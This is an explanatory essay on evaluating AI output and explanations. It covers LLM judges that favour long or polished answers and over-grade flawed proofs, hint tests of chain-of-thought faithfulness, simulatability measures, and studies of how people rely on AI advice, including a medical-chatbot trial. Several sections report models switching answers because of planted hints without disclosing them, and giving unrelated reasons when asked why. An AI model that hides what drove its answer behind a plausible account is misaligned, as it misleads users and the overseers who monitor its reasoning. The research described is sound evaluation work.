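AI judges cost less than people and are more decisive, but they also favor qualities unrelated to the truth. Wu and Aji found that, of all their judges, GPT-4 favored longer answers the most and the experts did so the least. GPT-4 sometimes identified factual errors in a long answer in its written reasons but still chose it over a short correct one. This was partly because the instructions told the judges to consider the level of detail.

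LLM judges do not always prefer longer text. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) compared normal passages with passages of more than 300 words, all of which contained the true answer to a question. GPT and LLaMA models chose the long passage between 40% and 55.5% of the time, which was not a significant preference. Extra text can seem helpful when a judge has to say which answer is "better", but it adds nothing when the judge only has to find one fact.

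GPT-4 and Claude-1 also tended to favour whichever answer came first, so Wu and Aji presented every pair in both orders. This cancels the bias on average, but it doubles the number of judgments needed and doesn't make any single judgment more reliable.

A model acting as a judge may also rate its own writing too highly. GPT-4 had written all the answers in Wu and Aji's study, so they added Claude-1 as a second judge. Claude-1 also rated fluent answers with major errors above accurate answers with bad grammar, so a preference for its own text can't fully explain GPT-4's ranking. The usual precaution is not to have a model judge its own work.

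Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared the preferences of AI judges with concrete measures of world knowledge, safety and instruction following. They found no correlation, and reported that the judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy and safety. A developer who used such a judge to choose between two models might simply pick the one with the more pleasing style.

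### Proofs that look rigorous

An AI judge of mathematical proofs has a narrower task, because it marks correctness against a rubric rather than picking a preferred response. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI judges on 272 university-level problems. Five AI models wrote the proofs, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking them from 0 to 1. A proof needed at least 0.9 to pass, so it could contain a small flaw in exposition but not an error in reasoning.

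In the subject where each judge was most lenient, its average mark was higher than the experts' by 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. But in complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave marks about 0.15 lower than the experts did, probably because the models required steps that a specialist takes for granted.

A model's overall pass rate can be close to the experts' even when it misgrades many proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, but DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. Out of 1,000 proofs, that makes about 128 wrong passes and 83 wrong failures, which mostly cancel out in the total. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues call the strongest judge, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama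 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

Some of the missed faults were basic. One proof assumed what it had to show, that a certain map leaves every rational number unchanged. An expert gave it 0.5 for circular reasoning. All seven judges missed this fault, and several gave the proof full marks. In a problem about graphs, the expert objected that the proof never used a condition that the claim depends on. GPT-5.2 Pro missed this and gave the proof 0.75, taking marks off because the text broke off before the end.

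Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the judges reward proofs that look rigorous. That is plausible, but they did not vary the style of any proof, so their study shows how much the marks were inflated but not why. A judge that can't follow an argument will miss circular reasoning even when the proof is clumsily written. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released several stronger models since the study.

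Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, come closer to separating fluent style from correct content. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, each chosen to cost a certain number of points under the marking scheme. This produced 48 solutions, graded from 0 to 7, that keep most of the original wording and layout. They compared graders using a form of kappa (1 is perfect agreement) that gives more weight to large differences than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76, but no AI judge reached 0.70, even when given the original solution and the marking scheme.

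Three of four judges examined in more detail also graded too generously. Using each judge's most common grade from 16 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro was 1.4 points too high on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.8 and Kimi K2.5 2.2, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 0.6 points too low. These are large errors on a seven-point scale. They show that well-written solutions can contain mistakes that judges often miss, but not whether the good writing made those mistakes harder to notice. To test that, the study would have needed badly written solutions with the same mistakes.

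### Testing the remedies

One remedy is to give the judge a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without either, the best judge's agreement with the human grades on the olympiad proofs was only 0.53. Providing both raised agreement by 0.06 on average. Some smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did worse with the extra material because they often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up. New research usually has no reference solution. First Proof is an exception, but a correct proof may use a different approach from the founders' own.

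A more detailed rubric may help less than expected. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric that penalised the use of advanced theorems without derivation. The correlation between its marks and the experts' went from 0.69 to 0.67. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that more detailed instructions would bring little further improvement. However, the experts had marked by the original rubric, so a judge that followed the new one should have agreed with them less. The small change suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro hardly applied the extra rule. The result doesn't show that a rubric aimed at the experts' own standard would fail.

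Ospanov and colleagues changed the grading procedure instead, having a model write a justification for every possible grade from 0 to 7. The same model then scores how fair each justification is, rescoring the promising ones most often. This reduced Gemini 3 Pro's overgrading from 1.4 points to 0.3 and Kimi K2.5's from 2.2 to 0.2, but Qwen3.5-27B went from too generous to one point too strict. Having to argue for a grade of 3 may force a model to look for errors that would justify that grade.

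Another remedy is to ask about one criterion at a time. Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, it rated short correct answers well above long ones with several minor errors (Elo ratings of 1158 and 993), though its overall ratings had favored the long ones. Crowd workers also rated the three criteria separately, but their judgments did not improve.

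But even when graders judged accuracy and language separately, one affected their rating of the other. GPT-4's accuracy rating for answers without factual errors was 1200 when they were in good English and 1018 when they had bad grammar. By the Elo formula, this gap means GPT-4 would call the grammatical answer more accurate about 74% of the time. The experts' ratings showed a smaller gap in the same direction, from 1180 to 1076. Accuracy also affected language ratings. GPT-4 gave a lower language rating to fluent answers with major factual errors (995) than to true answers with spelling mistakes (1051).

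Part of this may be justified. Bad grammar can change a claim enough to make it slightly untrue, and "language" here included coherence, which absurd advice may lack. The versions were also separate answers rather than rewordings of the same one. Still, these numbers are the most direct sign of a halo effect in any of these studies, and the judge had been asked about only one quality.

To measure the halo properly, an evaluator would rewrite the style of a solution and keep its content fixed. Hosking and colleagues came near to this, but their models wrote each response afresh. A better design starts from one sound solution and one with a planted error, and writes each in a plain and a polished style. If $M$ is the average correctness mark, the halo is

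$$H=M_{\text{polished}}-M_{\text{plain}},$$

worked out separately for the sound and the flawed solution. Suppose that the sound solution gets 0.9 in either style, while the flawed one gets 0.4 in plain prose and 0.6 when polished. The polish has then hidden a fifth of the scale's worth of error, and an average over both solutions would report only half of that.

An editor who polishes the false argument about dots may add the missing count of 2k + 1 without thinking, and so repair the argument. Someone should list the claims in both versions and check that they match. Clearer writing can also expose an error, so if a rewrite improves both clarity and confidence, the two effects could cancel and leave $H$ near zero. It is safer to start with changes that add no mathematical information, such as bold text, correct spelling or an assured tone, and to vary them one at a time.

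Errors are at least becoming easier to plant. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 plant them in olympiad solutions, then criticise and revise the result until the errors matched a target grade. When experts marked 50 of these solutions, 83% of the grades were within a point of the target. The team kept Claude Opus 4.6 out of the tests of judges, since a model may be too lenient towards its own work. Judges found the AI-made errors slightly easier to grade than the human-made ones. The AI-made errors also helped in training. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, graded such solutions 3.2 points too high on average before training on other examples, and only 0.3 points too high afterwards. Its agreement with the target grades was still just 0.35, so training had mostly made it stricter overall and had only partly taught it which solutions deserved lower grades.

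Paired versions are awkward to use with human referees. A referee who has found the error in the plain version will recognise it in the polished one, so each referee can read only one of the two, and First Proof had only two or three referees per solution in June. An AI judge can mark both versions in separate calls without remembering the first, and an evaluator can test the judge on hundreds of pairs before trusting it to mark correctness.

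## Does an explanation show how the model reached its answer?

Even a grader who marks correctness and exposition perfectly can't tell from the text whether the model used the argument it presents. Suppose a model has to add up the first 50 odd numbers, and the prompt contains an answer key that lists 2,500. The model copies 2,500 from the key and then writes the argument about dots, in which each odd number turns one square into the next. The answer is right and the argument is clear and true, but the model didn't use the argument to get the answer. Someone could test for this by changing the key to 2,600. If the model then answers 2,600 with an equally fluent argument, it took the number from the key.

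An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reports what produced the answer. Models can easily write plausible explanations that aren't faithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes two ways to collect explanations that may be unfaithful. In one, researchers gave models the correct answer and asked for convincing steps that lead to it. In the other, they repeated a question that a model had answered wrongly, adding a user's hesitant but correct guess, and the model switched to that answer. They wanted only cases in which the model's reasoning did not mention the guess, and discarded just three for mentioning it. Some of the remaining explanations may still be faithful, because a correct guess can lead a model to a derivation that it then actually uses.

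### When the real reason matters

For a proof, a sound argument is usually enough. A pupil who follows the argument about dots learns why the sums are squares, even if the model copied its number from an answer key. First Proof's referees don't need to know how a system found its proof either.

A programmer who wants to stop a model from repeating a mistake needs to know the real reason for it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. When the researchers changed the function's misleading parameter names, "max" and "min", to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 responses in 30 to 1 in 30. A programmer who thought Gemma had just made an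 arithmetic error would have looked for the problem in the wrong place.

The real reason for a model's answer also matters when the model may be biased. A bank's model might reject a loan application and cite the applicant's low income. The income may justify the rejection under the bank's rules, but the model might have approved the same application under a different surname. Checking whether the low income justifies the rejection would not reveal this.

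An unfaithful explanation can also mislead people about whether to trust a model in new cases. Suppose a model's explanation attributes a pneumonia diagnosis to a shadow on an X-ray, but the model actually relied on a mark that one hospital prints on its images. Doctors at that hospital may see good results for years, but the model will fail at other hospitals. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) singles out health care, finance and law as fields where convincing but unfaithful explanations can do serious harm.

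### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test of faithfulness in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. These features shifted the models' answers but never appeared in the models' explanations.

Young's own version of the test starts by asking a model a multiple-choice question without a hint. The model then gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch. An AI judge then reads the model's working text and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. The result is a disclosure rate:

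$$\text{disclosure rate}=\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer that the working attributes to the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}.$$

A 2025 Anthropic study applied this kind of test to reasoning models, using six types of hint. According to Young, it found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and recorded 10,276 switches. The models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They disclosed 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints presented as the model's own earlier answer.

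DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain part of the difference, but the choice of judge also has a large effect. When Young replaced the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with a keyword search backed by three other AI judges, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. For the professor hint, it rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. The choice of method also changed the rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models under one method and first under the other. Young concludes in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) that a single figure such as 39% doesn't describe an objective property of a model.

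These rates concern the working text, which many users never read. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The prompt asked for exactly one option, which may explain why fewer final answers mentioned the hint, but a user who read only the answer would usually not have learned about it.

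### Newer models and direct questions

Anthropic stated in several system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, that the test was uninformative because its newer models hardly ever followed planted hints. A project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used an automated research system to check this on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports that every model still followed wrong hints some of the time. The GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often and rarely acknowledged it. But OpenAI, Google and (for its newer models) Anthropic show only a summary of the model's reasoning, which could have left out an acknowledgement.

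All 30 models were less likely to disclose a hint when it was right than when it was wrong, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some models might have reached the right answer on their own, so the project removed every question that a model got right at least once in repeated attempts without the hint. The gap shrank to 19 points but remained for all 30 models. Outcome grading would miss these undisclosed correct hints, because a model that copies one gets full marks.

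Anthropic reported a 39% disclosure rate for DeepSeek-R1. The project got a much higher rate with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. When the much older Claude 3 Opus judged the same texts, the rate was close to Anthropic's, and nobody has established which judge is right.

Whether a model discloses a hint may also depend on where the hint appears. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested 5,100 samples in which a user's preference was either stated or implied, in either the user's message or a tool's output. The paper notes that a model can often adapt its answer to a preference without reasoning at length, so its written reasoning may be an optional report. Models could disclose the hint more often in tasks where they must use it over several steps.

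An evaluator could also ask the model why it gave its answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, had three open models make lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave out an item it almost always included, such as Einstein. The share of lists that included the item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the sentence.

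The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. When the planted reason was mild (pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name), the three models gave it in 14%, 35% and 71% of their replies. When it was hatred of humans, they gave it in 1%, 5% and 18%. Otherwise they usually offered an unrelated reason, such as wanting to cover a variety of fields. The rates are probably somewhat too low, because the researchers seem to have asked the question even when the list still included the item.

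### Predicting the next answer

A hint test can detect only the influence that the researcher planted. A more general test is simulatability, which measures how well someone who has read a model's explanation can predict its answers to related questions. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there rarely eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly was hard to find there too. When asked, it said it was not. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it gave readers a false idea of how GPT-4 would answer.

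In simpler tests, readers see the model's explanation of its answer to a question, then predict that same answer. If the explanation includes a line like "so the answer is yes", readers can get a perfect score without learning anything else about the model. Chen and colleagues avoid this by testing readers only on new questions, which they call counterfactuals.

Suppose that a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. An evaluator writes four more questions, about sparrows, penguins, ostriches and bats. The explanation says nothing about bats, so the evaluator drops that question. For the other three, the set $C^*$, a reader who trusts the explanation predicts "yes". Precision is the share of these predictions that match what the model actually answers:

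$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{predicted answer to }x'=\text{actual answer to }x'\right].$$

If the model says that sparrows can fly but penguins and ostriches can't, its explanation has a precision of 1/3. Every answer is correct, and only the explanation is wrong.

Generality measures how varied the questions are that the explanation helps a reader to predict. It is one minus the average similarity $\alpha$ between two of them:

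$$\text{generality}=1-\operatorname{mean}_{x'\neq x''}\,\alpha(x',x'').$$

One option for $\alpha$ is the Jaccard similarity of the two questions' words, leaving out common ones such as "can". "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can penguins fly?" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. The other two pairs also have a similarity of 1/3, so generality is 2/3. Replacing the third question with "Can an ostrich cross a river by air?", which shares no words with the other two, would raise generality to 8/9. Precision could stay at 1/3, since an explanation can apply to many questions and mislead readers about most of them.

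Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Precision was between 77% and 84%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Explanations the models wrote before answering were no more precise overall than ones they wrote afterwards. To check the measure, the researchers made the models defend answers they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

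They also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012), although different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.388. Each precision score came from only a few questions, so the true relationship between plausibility and precision could be somewhat stronger. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that training a model for human approval will make its explanations more faithful.

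A model can have low precision even when it follows its own explanation. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that says omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will predict that the model thinks pigs can use chopsticks, but the model may not know that pigs are omnivores. It would then fail the test even though it applied its stated rule consistently.

Predictions are harder to score when a model writes a whole text, because a reader can't guess every word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) lets the reader predict a range of possible outputs and counts the prediction as successful if the model's text falls within that range. The explanation has to narrow the range considerably. Otherwise, a vague explanation such as "I summarised the main points" would pass, because almost any summary would fit it.

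### Twelve people rank fact-checks

Readers can judge several aspects of an explanation without being able to tell whether it is faithful. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) studies models that compare a claim with two pieces of evidence and explain why they are unsure of their verdict. The method uses the model's internal activity to find pairs of phrases that influence each other, and labels each pair as agreeing or conflicting. The model then writes its explanation around those pairs. Twelve online participants ranked 120 explanations of 40 claims on five criteria, including helpfulness and lack of redundancy, comparing two versions of the method with an ordinary request to explain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, reports that people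 generally preferred the new explanations.

Twelve people are too few to establish small differences, and a ranking doesn't show how much better one explanation is than another. The participants also couldn't have judged faithfulness, which the researchers measured separately by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into the claim and evidence. A faithful explanation should tend to mention the inserted words that change the model's uncertainty most. The correlation between how much a word changed the uncertainty and whether the explanation mentioned it averaged −0.094 for the ordinary explanations and 0.062 for the better version of the new method. So people preferred the more faithful explanations here, but even those were only slightly more likely to mention words that changed the uncertainty more.

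Sun also trained models to score higher on one measure of faithfulness and found that the gains did not reliably carry over to other measures. A high score on a single measure is therefore weak evidence that a model's explanations are faithful in general.

### Can behaviour reveal a cause?

Most of these tests change the input and observe the output, so they can only suggest what happened inside the model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test therefore does not distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. Any account in ordinary language has to leave out most of a model's computation, so an explanation may omit the hint and still report other influences accurately.

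Their main evidence separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the model's written reasoning. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 10% without the hint. The researchers add the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it, and the probability rises to 30%, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. They then remove the hint and insert the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. If the probability is now 50%, the indirect effect is 40 points. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts only the direct effect as unfaithful, because it bypasses the written reasoning. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three of their small models on all three tasks, even when the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

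The researchers also sampled many explanations for each question. Across 16 attempts, one model mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90% of cases. Their AI judge caught only 31% of such mentions in a check against human labels, so the exact rates are doubtful.

This is a good defence of working text as evidence for researchers. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, also suggests that working text may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. But a user normally reads one explanation, not 16. And, as Miller found, people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why the answer was B instead of A. In a hint test, the answer changed from A to B because of the hint, so an explanation that omits the hint doesn't answer the user's question, even if the rest is accurate.

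Karvonen and colleagues reply to the wider objection by treating an explanation as a claim about behaviour. If the parameter names misled Gemma, for example, changing them should remove the error, and anyone can test this without knowing how Gemma works inside. The researchers automated the procedure with an AI agent that looks for odd responses in real conversations, proposes a cause and tests it by editing the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments.

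They then tested whether evidence from inside the model would help. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour of one of two smaller models. Its predictions were no better with three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features than with the conversation alone. The tools often picked up both the feature and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. One tool's output included an explicit cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Similar tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers trained a hidden habit into a model and others had to find it, so they may still be useful for ordinary behaviour.

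For now, editing the prompt is the more dependable check, but it covers only the edits people think to try. If a bank's model bases a loan decision on the applicant's surname but its explanation cites income, the explanation will pass unless someone tests a different surname.

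## Does a better explanation help people reach better answers?

An evaluator can give people an explanation, set them a task and score what they do, rather than grade the explanation itself. In the shop example, the owner has to decide whether to run the new billing code, and the note that leads more owners to test the accounting export first scores higher. This method doesn't require a rubric for clarity, and polished writing raises the score only if it changes what readers do. However, the evaluator has to find readers, and their results also depend on what they already know and how well they question the model.

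### Three scores to compare

The score of people using a model means little without the scores of similar people working alone and of the model alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites research on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 55% of the time, people with AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%. The AI improved people's accuracy, but for a website that only needed to minimize mistakes, using the AI alone would have been better.

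Experts who use a model can also score lower than the model does alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which physicians scored a median of 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) looked for the same pattern across 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. But people with AI did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone.

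Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI outperformed people working alone by a larger margin in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. They call this result exploratory, since those experiments may also have differed in their tasks or participants. The result also compares having an explanation with having none, so it can't show that a clearer explanation would help more.

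### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

People can improve their scores simply by doing whatever an accurate model tells them. Appropriate reliance is more demanding. It means accepting a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure this, calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. One simple measure is

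$$D=P(\text{accept}\mid\text{advice is right})-P(\text{accept}\mid\text{advice is wrong}).$$

$D$ is 0 for someone who accepts everything, even if the model is right 95% of the time, and 1 for someone who never misjudges the advice.

An early experiment with ChatGPT shows why the two cases need separate scores. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge the truth of claims that other people had written to be deceptive. One group saw only the claims. The other four also saw passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT, both of these, or a pair of ChatGPT explanations arguing for and against the claim. The first two columns of figures are the measured results. The last two are calculations of what people's overall accuracy would be if the model were right 90% or 50% of the time and people treated its explanations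 the same way.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Overall, model right 90% of the time | Overall, model right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59.8% | 55.0% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 76.5% | 66.5% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 81.8% | 61.0% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | 71.3% | 64.5% |

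The single explanation raised accuracy by 26 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 14 when ChatGPT was wrong. Since each claim is either true or false, anyone who misjudged a claim when ChatGPT was wrong had agreed with ChatGPT. People who read the explanation therefore accepted 87% of its right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, which gives a $D$ of 0.22. People who read the Wikipedia passages never saw ChatGPT's verdict, but if agreeing with it counts as accepting it, their $D$ was 0.33.

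By these figures, people do better overall with the explanation than with the passages once the model is right more than about 70% of the time. As models improve, a test that reports only overall accuracy will therefore increasingly favour persuasive explanations, even if readers miss most of the remaining errors. Developers should separately report how well people do when the model is wrong.

In the experiment itself, ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. People who saw its explanations judged 74% correctly, about the same as the 73% for people who saw the passages, but they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. The 35% figure is imprecise because each group had only 16 people and each person saw four or five wrong explanations on average.

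When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said a claim about a judge's death and burial was false, then gave details that confirmed it. A more skilful writer would have removed the contradiction, which was the reader's best clue that the explanation was wrong.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed school leavers the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong.

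| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.9% | 47% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 53% |
| The model's full working text | 76.0% | 45% |

Again, the one-sided argument made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The two-sided argument made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group of 25 people judged only about 100 wrong answers in total, so the fall from 47% to 42% amounts to about five judgments. Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for "only" is weak, because people who saw the working text were right just as often overall (60.4%). Still, in both experiments, people who saw two-sided explanations caught more wrong answers than people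 who saw one-sided ones, though they also rejected more right answers.

### More words, more confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. They scored the estimates by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that readers did not get from the explanations.

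The researchers then varied the explanations, which began by saying that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short one 34, while the shortest gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. People trusted longer explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

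When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the model's stated confidence happened to match its internal probability, people's estimates were closer to the truth, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they didn't, they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Outside an experiment, people can look up the answer or ask an expert, so honestly stated confidence would probably be more useful in a test that allowed this.

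### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

People in these experiments read a finished text, but in ordinary use they also have to ask the question. Andrew Bean of Oxford, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, ran a study to find out whether chatbots help the public decide what to do about symptoms. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that much can go wrong in the process.

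Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. All three agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind the choice. The team collected responses until each group had produced 600.

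The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and the same two questions.

| Model | Chose the right action alone | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Fewer than 34.5% of responses from people using any of the models named a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. If a third of model users' responses named one, the control group's rate would be about 47%. Every group chose the right action in roughly 43% of cases, with no significant difference between groups. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

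In the table, the models named a relevant condition in an average of 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario but in only 69% of conversations, so they often lacked information that the user had. Users then named a relevant condition in only about a third of their final responses. This second drop was larger, and it happened after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition.

The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. These conversations contained the right information but didn't single it out or emphasize it enough, and a rubric that gave a point for mentioning meningitis would not have measured this problem.

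Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users supplied more later. Some asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the answers they got. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but a model told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to get emergency care.

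*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) attributes the gap to the absence of history-taking in medical benchmarks. Benchmarks supply a case that somebody has already written up, while a doctor has to get the facts from the patient. In a classic study of 80 outpatients, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot that asked better questions could reduce the first loss in the Oxford study, but reducing the second would require clearer advice about which of the suggested conditions matters most.

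The participants acted out a written scenario for £2.25. Someone who really had the headache would know more about it than the scenario says and would probably try harder. The researchers also did not vary how the models explained their advice. The study therefore shows that useful knowledge failed to reach people, but not how much of the loss a better explanation would recover.

### Do exams and simulated patients predict the result?

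Developers would not need to test with 1,298 people if a cheaper test predicted these failures. Bean and colleagues first tried MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with the results of the people who used it. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

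They then replaced the participants with simulated users, language models that play the human side of a conversation. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than real people did. They were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. When simulated patients chose the right action ten points more often in one scenario than in another, real people did so only two or three points more often. How often simulated patients named a relevant condition in a scenario was unrelated to how often real people did. These estimates have wide margins of error because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they give developers no reason to replace real people with simulated patients.

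### Studies with newer models

The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. Some later studies used newer models but asked different questions. For *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people who said they had medical training. Participants answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight models and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. People who read GPT-5.1's analysis changed a wrong answer to a right one in 25.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 2.4%. The figures were 20.0% and zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 15.1% and 6.6% for one small open model.

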